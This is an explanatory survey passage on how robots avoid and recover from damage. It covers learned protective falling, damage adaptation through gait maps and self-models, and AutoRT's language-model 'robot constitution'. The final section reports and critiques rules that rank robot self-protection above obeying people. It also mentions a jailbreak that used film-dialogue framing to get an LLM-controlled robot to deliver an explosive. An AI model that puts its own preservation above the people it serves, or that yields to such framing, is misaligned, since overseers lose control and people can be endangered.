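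*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) tested a different predictor on Digit, a 1.6-metre two-legged robot, while it stood in place. In simulation, the predictor gave 1.17 seconds of warning without false alarms when the pushes resembled those in its training data, which all came from behind. Pushes from the side raised the false-alarm rate to 13%. Further training on side pushes brought the rate close to zero but shortened the warning.

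Digit's alarm activates a recovery controller, which kept the simulated robot on its feet in 97% of cases where it would otherwise have fallen. This raises a problem for SafeFall, because its training data show only that a particular walking policy failed to prevent a fall, and another controller might have prevented it. A robot with a good recovery controller could try that first and switch to the falling policy only if recovery fails, although the attempt would use up some of the warning time.

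The predictor also depends on how the robot walks. When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking policy with a different gait, the falling policy still halved the peak contact force compared with damping the joints, but they had to retrain the predictor. A robot that is learning to walk keeps changing its gait, so its predictor could become unreliable when falls are most common.

*Falling*, from the documentation of the robot football team B-Human, describes a similar difficulty. The team's software detects a fall when the robot's centre of mass moves outside the area supported by its feet and keeps moving away. With learned gaits, the centre of mass is often outside that area during normal walking, so the team adjusted the rule to avoid false alarms.

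### Deciding which parts should take the impact

The falling policy trains in episodes of 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, that cover only the fall and the impact. Longer episodes would make it harder to determine which movements improved or worsened the landing.

The reward penalizes three kinds of load. For contact forces, the penalty is

P = (1/N) Σ wᵢFᵢ + 0.3 max(wᵢFᵢ)

Fᵢ is the contact force on body part i beyond that part's own weight, N is the number of parts in contact, and wᵢ is how fragile the part is. Meng and colleagues set wᵢ based on replacement cost and how much the robot needs each part. It is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows.

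A force of 1,000 newtons on the torso gives a penalty of 500 + 150 = 650. If the torso and a thigh take 500 newtons each, the penalty is only 325, so the robot gains by spreading the impact. A force of 1 newton on the head gives a penalty of 1,300, twice the penalty for 1,000 newtons on the torso.

Dividing by N has the side effect of lowering the penalty when other parts touch the floor, even if the head hits just as hard. If the head hits with 10 newtons, the penalty is 13,000, but it drops to 8,000 if an elbow is also resting lightly on the floor. Each additional part in contact lowers the penalty further, but the second term stops it from falling below 3,000.

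The next penalty is for joint reaction forces, which hold neighbouring body parts together. The simulated shapes of neighbouring parts overlap slightly, which produces enormous contact forces that would not occur on a real robot, so the researchers ignore those contacts and compare the force in each joint with its mechanical limit instead. Their published formula also penalizes forces below the limit, which is probably a mistake.

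The last penalty is for torque overload:

Σ max(τᵢ/τ̄ᵢ − 1, 0)

τᵢ is the torque that the impact puts on joint i, and τ̄ᵢ is the most its motor is rated for. A joint at two and a half times its rating adds 1.5, and a joint within its rating adds nothing. Smaller penalties discourage abrupt movements and hitting the joint limits.

Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator uses simple body shapes and drops the robot from just above the ground, at random angles and in postures close to standing. This lets the learner quickly try many ways of landing. The second stage uses detailed body shapes and also starts the robot from moments in the recorded runs when the predictor detected a fall. The two stages take 280 hours on a graphics processor.

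The policy usually pulls up the legs so that the lower body lands first. In a sideways fall, it turns the sturdy torso towards the ground and keeps the head up. It sometimes rotates the waist by 180 degrees, farther than a person could.

### How much softer the falls are

Meng and colleagues tested the policy in more than 5,000 simulated falls at starting speeds of up to 4 metres per second. The forces and torques in the table are averages of the peak value in each fall.

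| Response to a fall | Contact force (newtons) | Joint reaction force (newtons) | Joint torque (newton metres) | Torque relative to rating | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 | 4,096 | 613 | 12.45 | 99% |
| Hold a standing posture | 3,132 | 3,064 | 402 | 6.44 | 82% |
| Damp the joints | 3,138 | 2,844 | 304 | 5.73 | 56% |
| SafeFall, first stage only | 2,768 | 2,360 | 295 | 7.09 | 43% |
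| SafeFall, both stages | 1,279 | 1,361 | 132 | 2.47 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a 68.3% reduction in contact force, compares SafeFall with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it hits the ground. Damping, a setting in which the joints resist movement but do not try to hold a posture, is a fairer comparison because it is simple and needs no training. Compared with damping, SafeFall reduced contact force by 59%, joint torque by 57% and joint reaction force by 52%.

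The second stage accounts for most of the improvement. However, the researchers generated the test falls in the same way as the falls used for training in that stage, so the test favours the final policy.

Even with SafeFall, the peak torque averages about two and a half times the motor's rating. Meng and colleagues consider this safe because such motors can usually withstand three to five times their rating briefly. But the loads vary widely from fall to fall, so some could exceed that range.

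The researchers also pushed a real G1 from several directions as it walked, made it step off a 30-centimetre platform and tripped it with a rope at 3 metres per second. They used motion capture to measure the peak impulse, which is force added up over time, in this case a tenth of a second. It was 22.1% lower with SafeFall (286.1 newton seconds) than with damping (367.1 newton seconds).

They describe this as matching the simulation. It is close to the 18% reduction in impulse they found there, although they measured the simulated impulse over a single time step. It does not confirm the 59% reduction in contact force, because a short, hard blow and a longer, gentler one can have the same impulse. They also do not report how many falls the figures come from or whether fewer parts broke. The policy probably softens real falls, but how much damage it prevents is unknown.

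### Other methods of protective falling

Smaller robots can catch themselves with their hands. *Tripod Fall*, an earlier method tested on the small humanoid Nao, stops a fall partway by putting down a foot and then both hands. Meng and colleagues argue that the delicate hands of larger humanoids could not withstand this.

*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) also uses a G1, but its reward treats the torso as a critical part to protect, along with the head and pelvis, whereas SafeFall uses the torso as a cushion. The robot braces itself by bending its arms into a triangle, which puts more force on the wrists. The better choice depends partly on what the robot carries, since bracing on the wrists makes less sense if it has expensive hands.

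When Shi and colleagues rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms, it pushed its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. They replaced that reward with a penalty for harmful loads. In 162 simulated test conditions, the resulting policy had the lowest contact forces of the four methods they compared, but the robot's joints hit their limits slightly harder than when it held its starting posture.

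Their hardware evidence is weaker than SafeFall's. It consists of pictures and videos of a real G1 falling, with no measured forces. The researchers switched on the falling policy as they pushed the robot, so the test did not involve predicting a fall.

*Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the pose in which the robot ends up, for example one from which it can easily stand. The reward first favours a soft impact and then gradually adds a penalty for missing the pose. The researchers, at Disney Research, based the fragility weights on damage in earlier experiments. The weights run from 1 for the pelvis and legs to 4 for the head. Because the formula squares the weighted force, a blow to the head counts 16 times as much as the same blow to a leg.

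In a simulated test, the researchers gave a battery pack on the robot's back a protection weight of 5. The 95th-percentile force dropped from about 3,320 newtons to 810. They suggest that future policies could let a user increase the weight of a part that is nearly worn out, so that protection from falls would also take gradual wear into account.

Strauch and colleagues then pushed a real robot over with a stick, using ten different end poses. The same robot survived all the experiments without noticeable damage. This is more direct evidence of survival than the SafeFall paper offers, but the robot weighs only 16.2 kg and stands 84 cm tall. They did not test the robot without the policy, and their system has no fall predictor.

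The best evidence about breakage comes from tests of padding. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered vulnerable parts of a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. Unpadded robots typically suffered serious hardware failures within three falls, while the padded robot survived more than thirty without visible damage. The padding did not make the motors noticeably hotter during ten minutes of walking. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy that makes the robot land on its padded knees first, but the thirty falls tested only the padding. They have not yet tested how the material ages, and the cameras remain exposed.

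### Whether safer falls encourage more risk

Meng and colleagues argue that SafeFall will let researchers try more aggressive control, because a failure will no longer be catastrophic. But more aggressive control could cancel SafeFall's benefit if it makes the robot fall more often or at higher speed.

If the damage from a fall were proportional to its impulse, falling 28% more often would cancel out SafeFall's 22% reduction on the real robot. If damage were instead proportional to contact force, the 59% reduction in simulation would allow nearly two and a half times as many falls for the same total damage. Faster movement could cancel out the gain sooner, because a robot running at 3 metres per second has nine times the kinetic energy it has at 1 metre per second.

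There are signs that researchers would take more risks with a protected robot, though none of these studies measured this. Wang and colleagues sent their padded robot tumbling down stairs, cut its power during a flip and dropped it from 3 metres. These were tests of the padding, so they do not show what happens in everyday research. Strauch and colleagues suggest that robots could one day fall on purpose to cross extreme terrain.

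More falls are not necessarily a bad result, since learning twice as much for the same repair bill is still a gain. Damage per skill learned is therefore a more useful measure than damage per fall. By that measure, learning to walk from scratch on a real humanoid still looks expensive. The simulated humanoids in *STRIDE* each fell about 440 times, far more than the thirty or so falls that Wang and colleagues report.

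The risk to bystanders is a stronger objection. A softer landing for the robot is not necessarily safer for someone underneath it, so people nearby may be in more danger if protected robots fall more often.

### Stairs, furniture and people

SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage and that the robot would need vision to deal with them.

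*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a depth camera to a G1 and uses one policy to soften the fall and get the robot back up. In simulated falls on varied terrain, the robot recovered and stayed standing 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a version without the camera. On the real robot, the camera helped most in difficult cases such as diagonal falls towards stairs, where the version without it sometimes stood up only after a dangerous impact to its upper body. The size of the advantage on the real robot is uncertain because there were only five trials in each setting.

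Objects can also trap a robot after it falls. In *ROOF* (2026), a G1 learned in simulation to get up from under obstacles such as boards and tables. The real robot succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts, and usually failed when something could catch a limb, such as a ladder under a board.

SafeFall has no information about people either. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) reviewed 126 hazardous events involving humanoids and people. The most common type was a robot falling onto someone, with 18 cases. The events come from papers, company reports and online videos rather than an accident register, so they do not show how often such falls happen.

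Padding can also help. When Wang and colleagues had their robot hit a punching bag, padding its arm reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. But padding does not reduce the robot's weight, which could still trap a person.

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, discuss keeping people out of a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, and extending the zone in the direction the robot is moving. When someone comes close, the robot could shift its posture so that it would fall away from them if it lost power. Prather and Keller offer this as an example of what a standard might require, not as a recommendation.

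To avoid falling on a person, a robot might have to land on one of its fragile parts. A reward like SafeFall's would need a larger penalty for hitting people than for hitting its own head, and the robot would need sensors to detect where people are. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots. The requirements were still a committee draft in June 2026, and they cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access.

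## Robots that model their own bodies and adapt after damage

A robot that explores will sometimes damage itself despite its safeguards. Its old gait may then stop working, so it has to explore again with a weaker body. The robot usually diagnoses the fault and switches to a plan that engineers prepared. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, point out that this fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody prepared a suitable plan.

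An alternative, Intelligent Trial and Error, lets a robot adapt without diagnosing the damage. Before the robot is deployed, an algorithm uses a simulation of the intact robot to find thousands of different ways to move. After damage, the real robot tests a few of them and uses the results to update its predictions of how well the others will work.

### Filling a map with gaits

Cully and colleagues used a six-legged robot with 18 motors and a depth camera that estimated how far it had walked. Each gait has 36 settings, such as how far each joint swings and when, which is too many to search by trial and error on a damaged robot. The researchers therefore sorted gaits by six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. They rounded each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait.

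An algorithm called MAP-Elites then searched for the fastest gait of each kind:

1. It simulates 400 random gaits for five seconds each and stores the fastest of each kind.
2. It copies a stored gait, picked at random, and changes about two of its 36 settings.
3. It simulates the new gait and works out which kind it is.
4. It stores the new gait if it has none of that kind yet, or if the new one is faster than the one it has.
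5. It returns to step 2.

The search simulated 40 million gaits over two weeks on a 16-core computer and kept about 13,000 in the map. An ordinary search would have kept only the fastest gait, which might depend on the leg that later breaks. The map also keeps slower gaits that hardly use that leg.

### Updating the map after damage

The speeds in the map come from an intact, simulated robot. When the real robot's performance drops below a set level, it starts testing gaits from the map, and a Gaussian process estimates how wrong the map has become. After one test, the expected speed of any other gait is approximately

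map's prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

where k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. With the settings Cully and colleagues used, k is 0.75 for two gaits that differ by 25 percentage points in their use of one leg, 0.39 for a difference of 50 points and 0.17 for 75.

Suppose the robot's middle left leg has broken off, and the map holds only four gaits, which differ only in how much they use that leg. The robot tries the fastest gait first and reaches 0.08 metres per second instead of 0.32.

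| Time the leg should spend on the ground | Map's prediction (metres per second) | k | Expected speed after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (tested) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The robot next tests the gait with the highest expected speed plus a small bonus for uncertainty, which in this case is the gait that doesn't use the leg. Testing stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed the updated map predicts for any gait. If the gait reaches 0.25 metres per second, the search ends after two trials. The robot has learned to walk without the leg, although its software never identifies which leg is missing.

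### A minute to walk again

Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of the whole procedure on the real robot in each of six conditions. The table compares a standard hand-designed gait with the median result after adaptation.

| Condition | Standard gait (metres per second) | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
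| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

After adapting to a shortened leg, the robot walked as fast as it had with the standard gait when intact. Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight tests. The robot reached the limit of 20 tests in two of the 240 runs.

The researchers also tested an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Its map held more than 11,000 postures, each placing the gripper somewhere different. They tried 14 kinds of damage, including a joint stuck at 45 degrees and a joint that was always 45 degrees off. The arm usually got within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten attempts. In two conditions, it succeeded only 60% and 80% of the time because the map lacked the postures that would have worked.

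### Collisions the map prevents

For comparison, the arm also learned without a map, using Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. The search started from random joint angles, and the arm often hit itself. Cully and colleagues explain that one collision is unlikely to break the robot, but each motor keeps pushing until it detects that it is blocked, and hundreds of collisions can wear out the gearboxes.

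The comparison involved 210 runs of about 30 postures each, or more than 6,000 movements, so the researchers first simulated each posture with the damage included. If the simulated arm hit itself, they gave the posture a low score without trying it on the real arm.

The arm used the map without this check because MAP-Elites had already excluded every posture in which the simulated intact arm hit itself. Using the map also reduced the risk, because the arm needed fewer attempts.

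But a posture that is safe for an intact arm may not be safe for a damaged one. For example, suppose an arm has four equal links in a row, and the three joints between them bend the same way by 45, 90 and 90 degrees. The tip is about 0.7 of a link's length from the first link. If damage puts the first joint off by 45 degrees, so that all three bend by 90 degrees, the links form a square and the tip hits the start of the first link, even though the map still lists the posture as free of collisions.

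Cully and colleagues describe self-collisions as "much less likely" with the map, but they do not report how many occurred. The check they used for the comparison runs would have caught a case like the square, but it requires information about what the damage is, and their method is meant for robots that don't have this information.

### Adding a force limit

The six-legged robot's map ranks gaits only by speed, with no limit on impact forces. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) examined the risk this could pose to an iCub, which costs about €250,000, in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*. They had a simulated iCub learn to crawl with locked or misaligned joints, and counted a trial as unsafe if the total contact force exceeded a limit.

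With Intelligent Trial and Error, a median of about 29 out of 30 trials were unsafe. The method looked for the fastest crawl, which might have been too rough even for an intact iCub, so the damage may not be the main reason.

Papaspyros and colleagues added contact force to the map and used a second Gaussian process to correct the force predictions after damage. The robot then tests the behaviour with the highest value of

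expected improvement × probability of staying within the force limit

A crawl with an expected improvement of 0.05 metres per second and a 20% chance of being safe scores 0.010. Another with an expected improvement of 0.02 and a 90% chance of being safe scores 0.018, so the robot chooses the safer one. But if the riskier crawl had an expected improvement of 0.10, it would score 0.020, and the robot would choose it despite an 80% chance of exceeding the limit.

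Unsafe trials fell to fewer than 10 out of 30 in three damage conditions and to 14 in the fourth. That is a large improvement, but even ten unsafe trials could break a fragile robot.

Recovery can also put extra strain on what is left of the body. Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, simulated soft robots made of up to 25 blocks, with a fifth of the actuators jammed. In the worse of two damage cases, nine trials without any map improved the gait of 69 out of 75 robots. On average, the new gaits stretched the most strained parts of the body more, by about 0.3% of their length. When Zhang allowed only gaits that added no strain compared with the damaged robot's old gait, 48.7% of the average improvement remained. This rule applied to the choice of the final gait, so the nine trials could still strain the robot.

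A gait that works in a short test may get worse as the robot keeps walking. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addressed this with a simulated six-legged robot. The software learned in advance how gaits change over 12 seconds, then used what it had learned to interpret tests of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The robot ended up with a very poor gait 27.8 percentage points less often than with a method modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error.

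The reduction was only 17.6 points relative to a robot that kept its old gait, so the comparison method did about 10 points worse than not adapting. This does not contradict the results on the real robot, because the comparison method had only 24 gaits to choose from and Kim did not intend it as an exact copy of the original.

### Learning the shape of the body

A robot can instead work out the current state of its body and plan new movements from that. To do this it needs a self-model, an internal model of its body that it uses to predict what each movement will do. Engineers built the iCub's geometric model by hand, but a robot can also learn a self-model by moving.

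Researchers at Cornell University demonstrated self-modeling in 2006 with a four-legged robot that had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors. After a movement, the software generated 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the tilt readings. It then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. If three models predict tilts of 2, 3 and 2 degrees for one movement and −8, 1 and 10 degrees for another, testing the second movement will help much more in identifying the right model.

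After 16 movements, the software used the best model to plan a gait. The researchers then removed part of a leg. The software repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter and planned a new gait. Choosing the most informative movements worked better than choosing the same number at random. But this rule, like artificial curiosity, did not take danger into account, so it might choose a harmful movement.

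Hod Lipson, one of the Cornell researchers, later worked with Robert Kwiatkowski at Columbia University on an arm that learned its self-model with a neural network. Evarts (2019) reports in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* that the arm recorded about 1,000 random movements. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the real arm to within about 4 centimetres. The arm picked up objects and put them in a container every time when it corrected its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the model alone. When the researchers replaced a part with a deformed one, the robot detected the change, recorded new random movements and retrained the model. It then did the task almost as well as before.

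A model that predicts only the hand's position cannot predict whether the elbow will hit something. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore modelled the whole body, using several depth cameras. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) needed only one ordinary camera. Its model predicts which points in space the arm will occupy for any set of joint angles, so software can plan a path around a known obstacle.

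The model could not protect the arm while the arm was still collecting the model's training data, so the researchers used the joint encoders to detect collisions. If a joint did not get within half a degree of its target in one second, the software assumed a collision and stopped moving the joint in that direction. This method is simple and needs no model of the body, but the motor can push against the obstacle for up to a second each time.

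### Finding the body's structure without a camera

In 2023, Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin, in *Machine learning–driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology*, asked whether a robot could discover its structure from proprioception alone, without being given the order of its sensor signals. They measured how much each signal reveals about each other signal, a quantity called mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

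Here p(x, y) is how often signal X has the value x while Y has the value y, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each value occurs on its own. Suppose each signal is high half the time and low the other half. The mutual information is 0 bits if the signals vary independently, about 0.53 bits if they match 90% of the time, and 1 bit if they always match.

The results form a graph of how the signals are related, which the method uses to work out the geometry of the body parts and how they connect. In MIRMI's *How robots learn to recognize themselves*, an interview about the work, the researchers report that the method worked on a robot arm, a six-legged robot and a humanoid. They also suggest that a robot could use it to keep its model up to date, for example by treating a tool as a temporary part of its body.

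The robot still has to move to produce the signals. A 2019 forerunner that Nguyen and colleagues describe used data from random movements. In *Robot Body Schema Learning from Full-body Extero/Proprioception Sensors*, Jiang, Zhang and Wong (2024) combined proprioception with sensors that measure the surroundings, and correctly identified the structure of six simulated robots and one real one.

### How a wrong prediction reveals damage

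A robot can use a self-model to detect damage that no sensor measures directly. If a leg breaks below its last joint, the encoders still measure the joint angles correctly, but the robot no longer moves as the model predicts.

Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, tested self-modeling on a four-legged robot with 12 motors and a camera aimed at the ground. One neural network predicted how each command would move the body, and another estimated from the camera images how it had moved. When the researchers replaced the lower part of the right hind leg with a part half as long, the robot veered to the right and the prediction diverged from the camera-based estimate.

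To update the model, the damaged robot made random movements, known as motor babbling, for about 30 minutes, or 7,000 steps, after which it could walk forward again. This took nearly 30 times as long as a typical recovery with Intelligent Trial and Error, but the new model can also be used for tasks other than walking straight. Half an hour of motor babbling can put a lot of strain on a broken leg, and the researchers limited the commands to a range they considered safe.

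The arm that Hu, Lin and Lipson built detects damage by comparing its real silhouette with one predicted by its model. Both are black-and-white, 100-by-100-pixel images, and the error is the average squared difference between them. If a bent link is absent from 150 pixels where the model predicted it and covers 150 others, 300 of the 10,000 pixels differ and the error is 0.03. With a 3D-printed bent link, the mismatch was easy to see. Retraining the model on new images reduced it, and the researchers tried using between 10 and 10,000 images.

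A mismatch shows that something has changed, but it may not show what. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* (2025) compares predicted and measured joint angles. When one joint locked 10 degrees from its intended angle, the errors identified the correct joint. With a more serious fault, the software detected a problem but identified the wrong part. A slippery floor can also make an undamaged robot move differently than predicted, so an engineer has to set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for that.

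If a person can describe the damage, the robot may not need to explore. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) presents a model that adjusts its predictions immediately when given a description of the damage in ordinary language. The model predicted the robot's path more accurately than models trained only on the healthy robot, including one that had ten minutes of extra training data. This is probably the gentlest way to adapt, but it requires an accurate description.

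### A soft wrist that was cut, burned and glued

A soft body can lose part of its structure and keep working, though its stiffness changes. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a robot wrist from six plastic lattice tubes that lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. A camera inside the wrist tracks a printed marker to measure how far the wrist has bent, and software calculates the force and torque from this measurement.

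The researchers cut links in the lattice with scissors, melted others together and glued some of the cut ones back. In five tubes they measured, a single cut reduced the stiffness by 9 to 18%. After gluing, the tubes ranged from 12% softer to 9% stiffer than they were originally. Compressing one of the tubes by 3 millimetres took about 1 newton when it was intact and 0.8 after a cut, so software that still used the original stiffness would overestimate the force.

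There are 54 ways to damage a tube once in their scheme, and more than 26,000 combinations of up to three. Avtges and colleagues recorded about six hours of data, mostly from tubes with one instance of damage or none. They trained a neural network on these data and chose 30 representative damage states. After new damage, the network predicts the force for each state, and the software finds the weighted sum of the predictions that best fits a short set of measurements:

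F = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + a₃₀F₃₀

Suppose there are only two states, and the network predicts forces of 4 newtons for the first state and 2 for the second in one posture, and 6 and 2 newtons in another. If the measured forces are 3 newtons in the first posture and 4 in the second, giving each state a weight of one half fits both measurements exactly. Finding the weights is quick because the network does not need retraining.

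A single tube needed 30 seconds of data and 7 seconds of processing, and the average error fell by 87%. The whole wrist needed 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of processing, slightly more in total than the "under one minute" in the paper's abstract. Avtges and colleagues point out that speed matters because a partly broken robot may deteriorate further while it adapts.

They then mounted the wrist on a robot arm, which had to slide it along a curved surface using only the wrist's estimates of force. Before the damage, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. With one tube burned and another cut, it soon lost contact and failed to finish. After adaptation, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials.

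The wrist's own motors did not move it in this test, so it recovered only its ability to sense force. To adapt, it also needed reference measurements, which came from a separate force sensor and motion tracking. The researchers suggest that lifting a known weight could also provide them. The damage states they tested don't include gradual wear, but they report anecdotally that the method copes with it. That would be valuable because soft actuators often last only hours, or even minutes, in continuous use.

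## Robots that choose their own tasks and the rank of self-protection

A robot can also avoid damage by turning down a task that is likely to harm it. This matters most when nobody has checked the task in advance. Google DeepMind faced this problem with AutoRT, a system introduced in January 2024 that sent robots around office buildings to find tasks. Language models proposed the tasks and rejected some using a written list of rules.

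*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to collect varied training data with few supervisors. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings, with more than 20 running at the busiest times. One person usually supervised three to five robots.

### From a camera image to a task

Each robot had a mobile base, a camera and one arm with seven joints. It repeated five steps:

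1. The robot drove to a spot where it was likely to find objects to handle.
2. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, described the scene and listed objects in it.
3. A language model proposed tasks with those objects. Its prompt included the rules.
4. A language model with a different prompt filtered the proposals. It either assigned each task a method or rejected it.
5. The software picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

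The robots attempted tasks using one of three methods: a simple program for picking things up, a learned policy called RT-2, or remote control by a person. The simple program made about 95% of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. People succeeded in 82% of their attempts, and RT-2 in fewer than 5%. Training on the data from these attempts improved an older policy, RT-1, only modestly. It picked up objects from different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, compared with none before the training.

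### A constitution for robots

Ahn and colleagues called their rules a robot constitution. The most general ones adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction:

| Rank | Asimov's laws | AutoRT's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction | Do not injure people |
| 2 | Obey people | Protect yourself |
| 3 | Protect yourself | Obey people |

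AutoRT's rules put self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to ask for something that endangered the robot than the other way around. The researchers dropped the clause about inaction because the robots could do little to help anyone and the researchers did not want to bias them towards inaction.

More specific rules barred tasks that involved living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, needed two arms, or required lifting anything heavier than a book. The weight limit probably protected the arms more than the general rule on self-protection did. Sample answers in the filter's prompt cite the weight limit to reject a water jug and a door, but none cites the self-protection rule.

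The language models worked from text about the scene, so they had no information about hot motors or worn gears. Other safeguards partly made up for this. A robot paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and people could stop it with a physical button. A supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless the workspace was fenced off. Staff also removed dangerous objects beforehand.

### What the filter missed

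To test the filter, the researchers checked 259 proposed tasks by hand and found 31 that were unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of them, or 55%. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, which matters less because the robot can do another task instead.

All 14 bad tasks that passed were meant for remote control, and the human operators rejected them. The prompt for these tasks called for complex and creative movements. As with the curious iCub, the pressure to try something new led to more proposals that a safeguard had to block.

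In a harder test, the researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. They varied whether the constitution was in the prompt for proposing tasks, the filter, or both. The table shows how many of the tasks left after filtering were acceptable.

| Prompt that proposed the tasks | No filter | Filter without the constitution | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
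| Encouraged unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 11 of 43 | 13 of 15 |
| Contained no rules | 9 of 50 | 5 of 34 | 8 of 14 |
| Contained the constitution | 35 of 50 | 26 of 39 | 25 of 30 |

The filter was useless without the rules. With them, it caught 34 of 36 bad tasks when the prompt that generated the tasks had encouraged danger, but only 10 of 15 when that prompt already included the rules. The bad tasks were presumably less obvious in the second case. Even with the rules at both stages, one in six of the tasks that passed the filter was unacceptable, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that such a system needs some human supervision.

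They measured the variety of the data and the quality of the tasks, but not wear on the robots. The picking program alone failed nearly 58,000 times, and each failed attempt still used the arm.

### Rules written by a model

A year later, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the idea in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They argue that a handwritten constitution can't cover the many rare situations a robot may meet. Their software starts with an ordinary photo, adds a hazard such as a small child next to the robot, and writes instructions and safety rules for the new scene. It also draws on hospital reports of injuries.

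They used the results to build constitutions and a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark, which checks whether a model recognizes undesirable instructions. With the best constitution, answers agreed with people's judgments 84.3% of the time. Automatically revising the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

The examples mostly concern harm to people, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would protect the robot. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ.

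By 2026, researchers were treating a constitution as one safeguard among several. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a proposal from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford to combine explicit rules with checks at several stages and training data about safety. One reason is that people can get a language model to ignore its rules. In one case, framing the instructions as film dialogue got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. A similar trick could presumably make it accept a task that would break the robot.

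### Orders, people and the robot's own safety

If someone orders a robot to lift a box that would burn out its shoulder motor, Asimov's laws require it to obey, while AutoRT's rules require it to refuse. Refusing makes sense for a fleet that collects data, because one missed task hardly matters. But a firefighter who knowingly sends a robot into a burning building needs it to obey.

Suppose a shelf is about to fall on someone. Asimov's First Law requires the robot to help, even if the shelf would crush its arm. AutoRT's rules do not require it to help, and if a bystander told the robot to hold up the shelf, it would have to refuse to protect itself from damage. This was a minor drawback for AutoRT's robots, which could do little in an emergency, but it would be a serious one for a strong humanoid in a home.

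A strict ranking also leaves out how much is at stake. Asimov's laws require a robot to carry out a trivial order even if doing so destroys it, while a robot following AutoRT's rules must disobey an urgent order to avoid a scratch. Every movement wears the gears a little, so the AutoRT rules would forbid almost every task if read literally, but they worked because a language model applied them loosely.

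A robot that weighs its goals against each other, instead of ranking them strictly, can get stuck. In Asimov's story "Runaround", which Sermanet and colleagues retell, a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. If obedience strictly outranked self-protection, the robot would go straight in. But the order was casual and the robot's self-protection is unusually strong, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two balance. The iCub's arm stopped for a similar reason when the pull towards its target equalled the push from a force field.

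An engineer could balance obedience and self-protection by setting a limit on damage. The robot would obey orders expected to cause damage below the limit and refuse those above it unless an authorized person raised the limit. Protecting people would override both rules. This approach is difficult because the robot has to predict the damage before it acts.

### Empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose a measure that does not depend on worded laws. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

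E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

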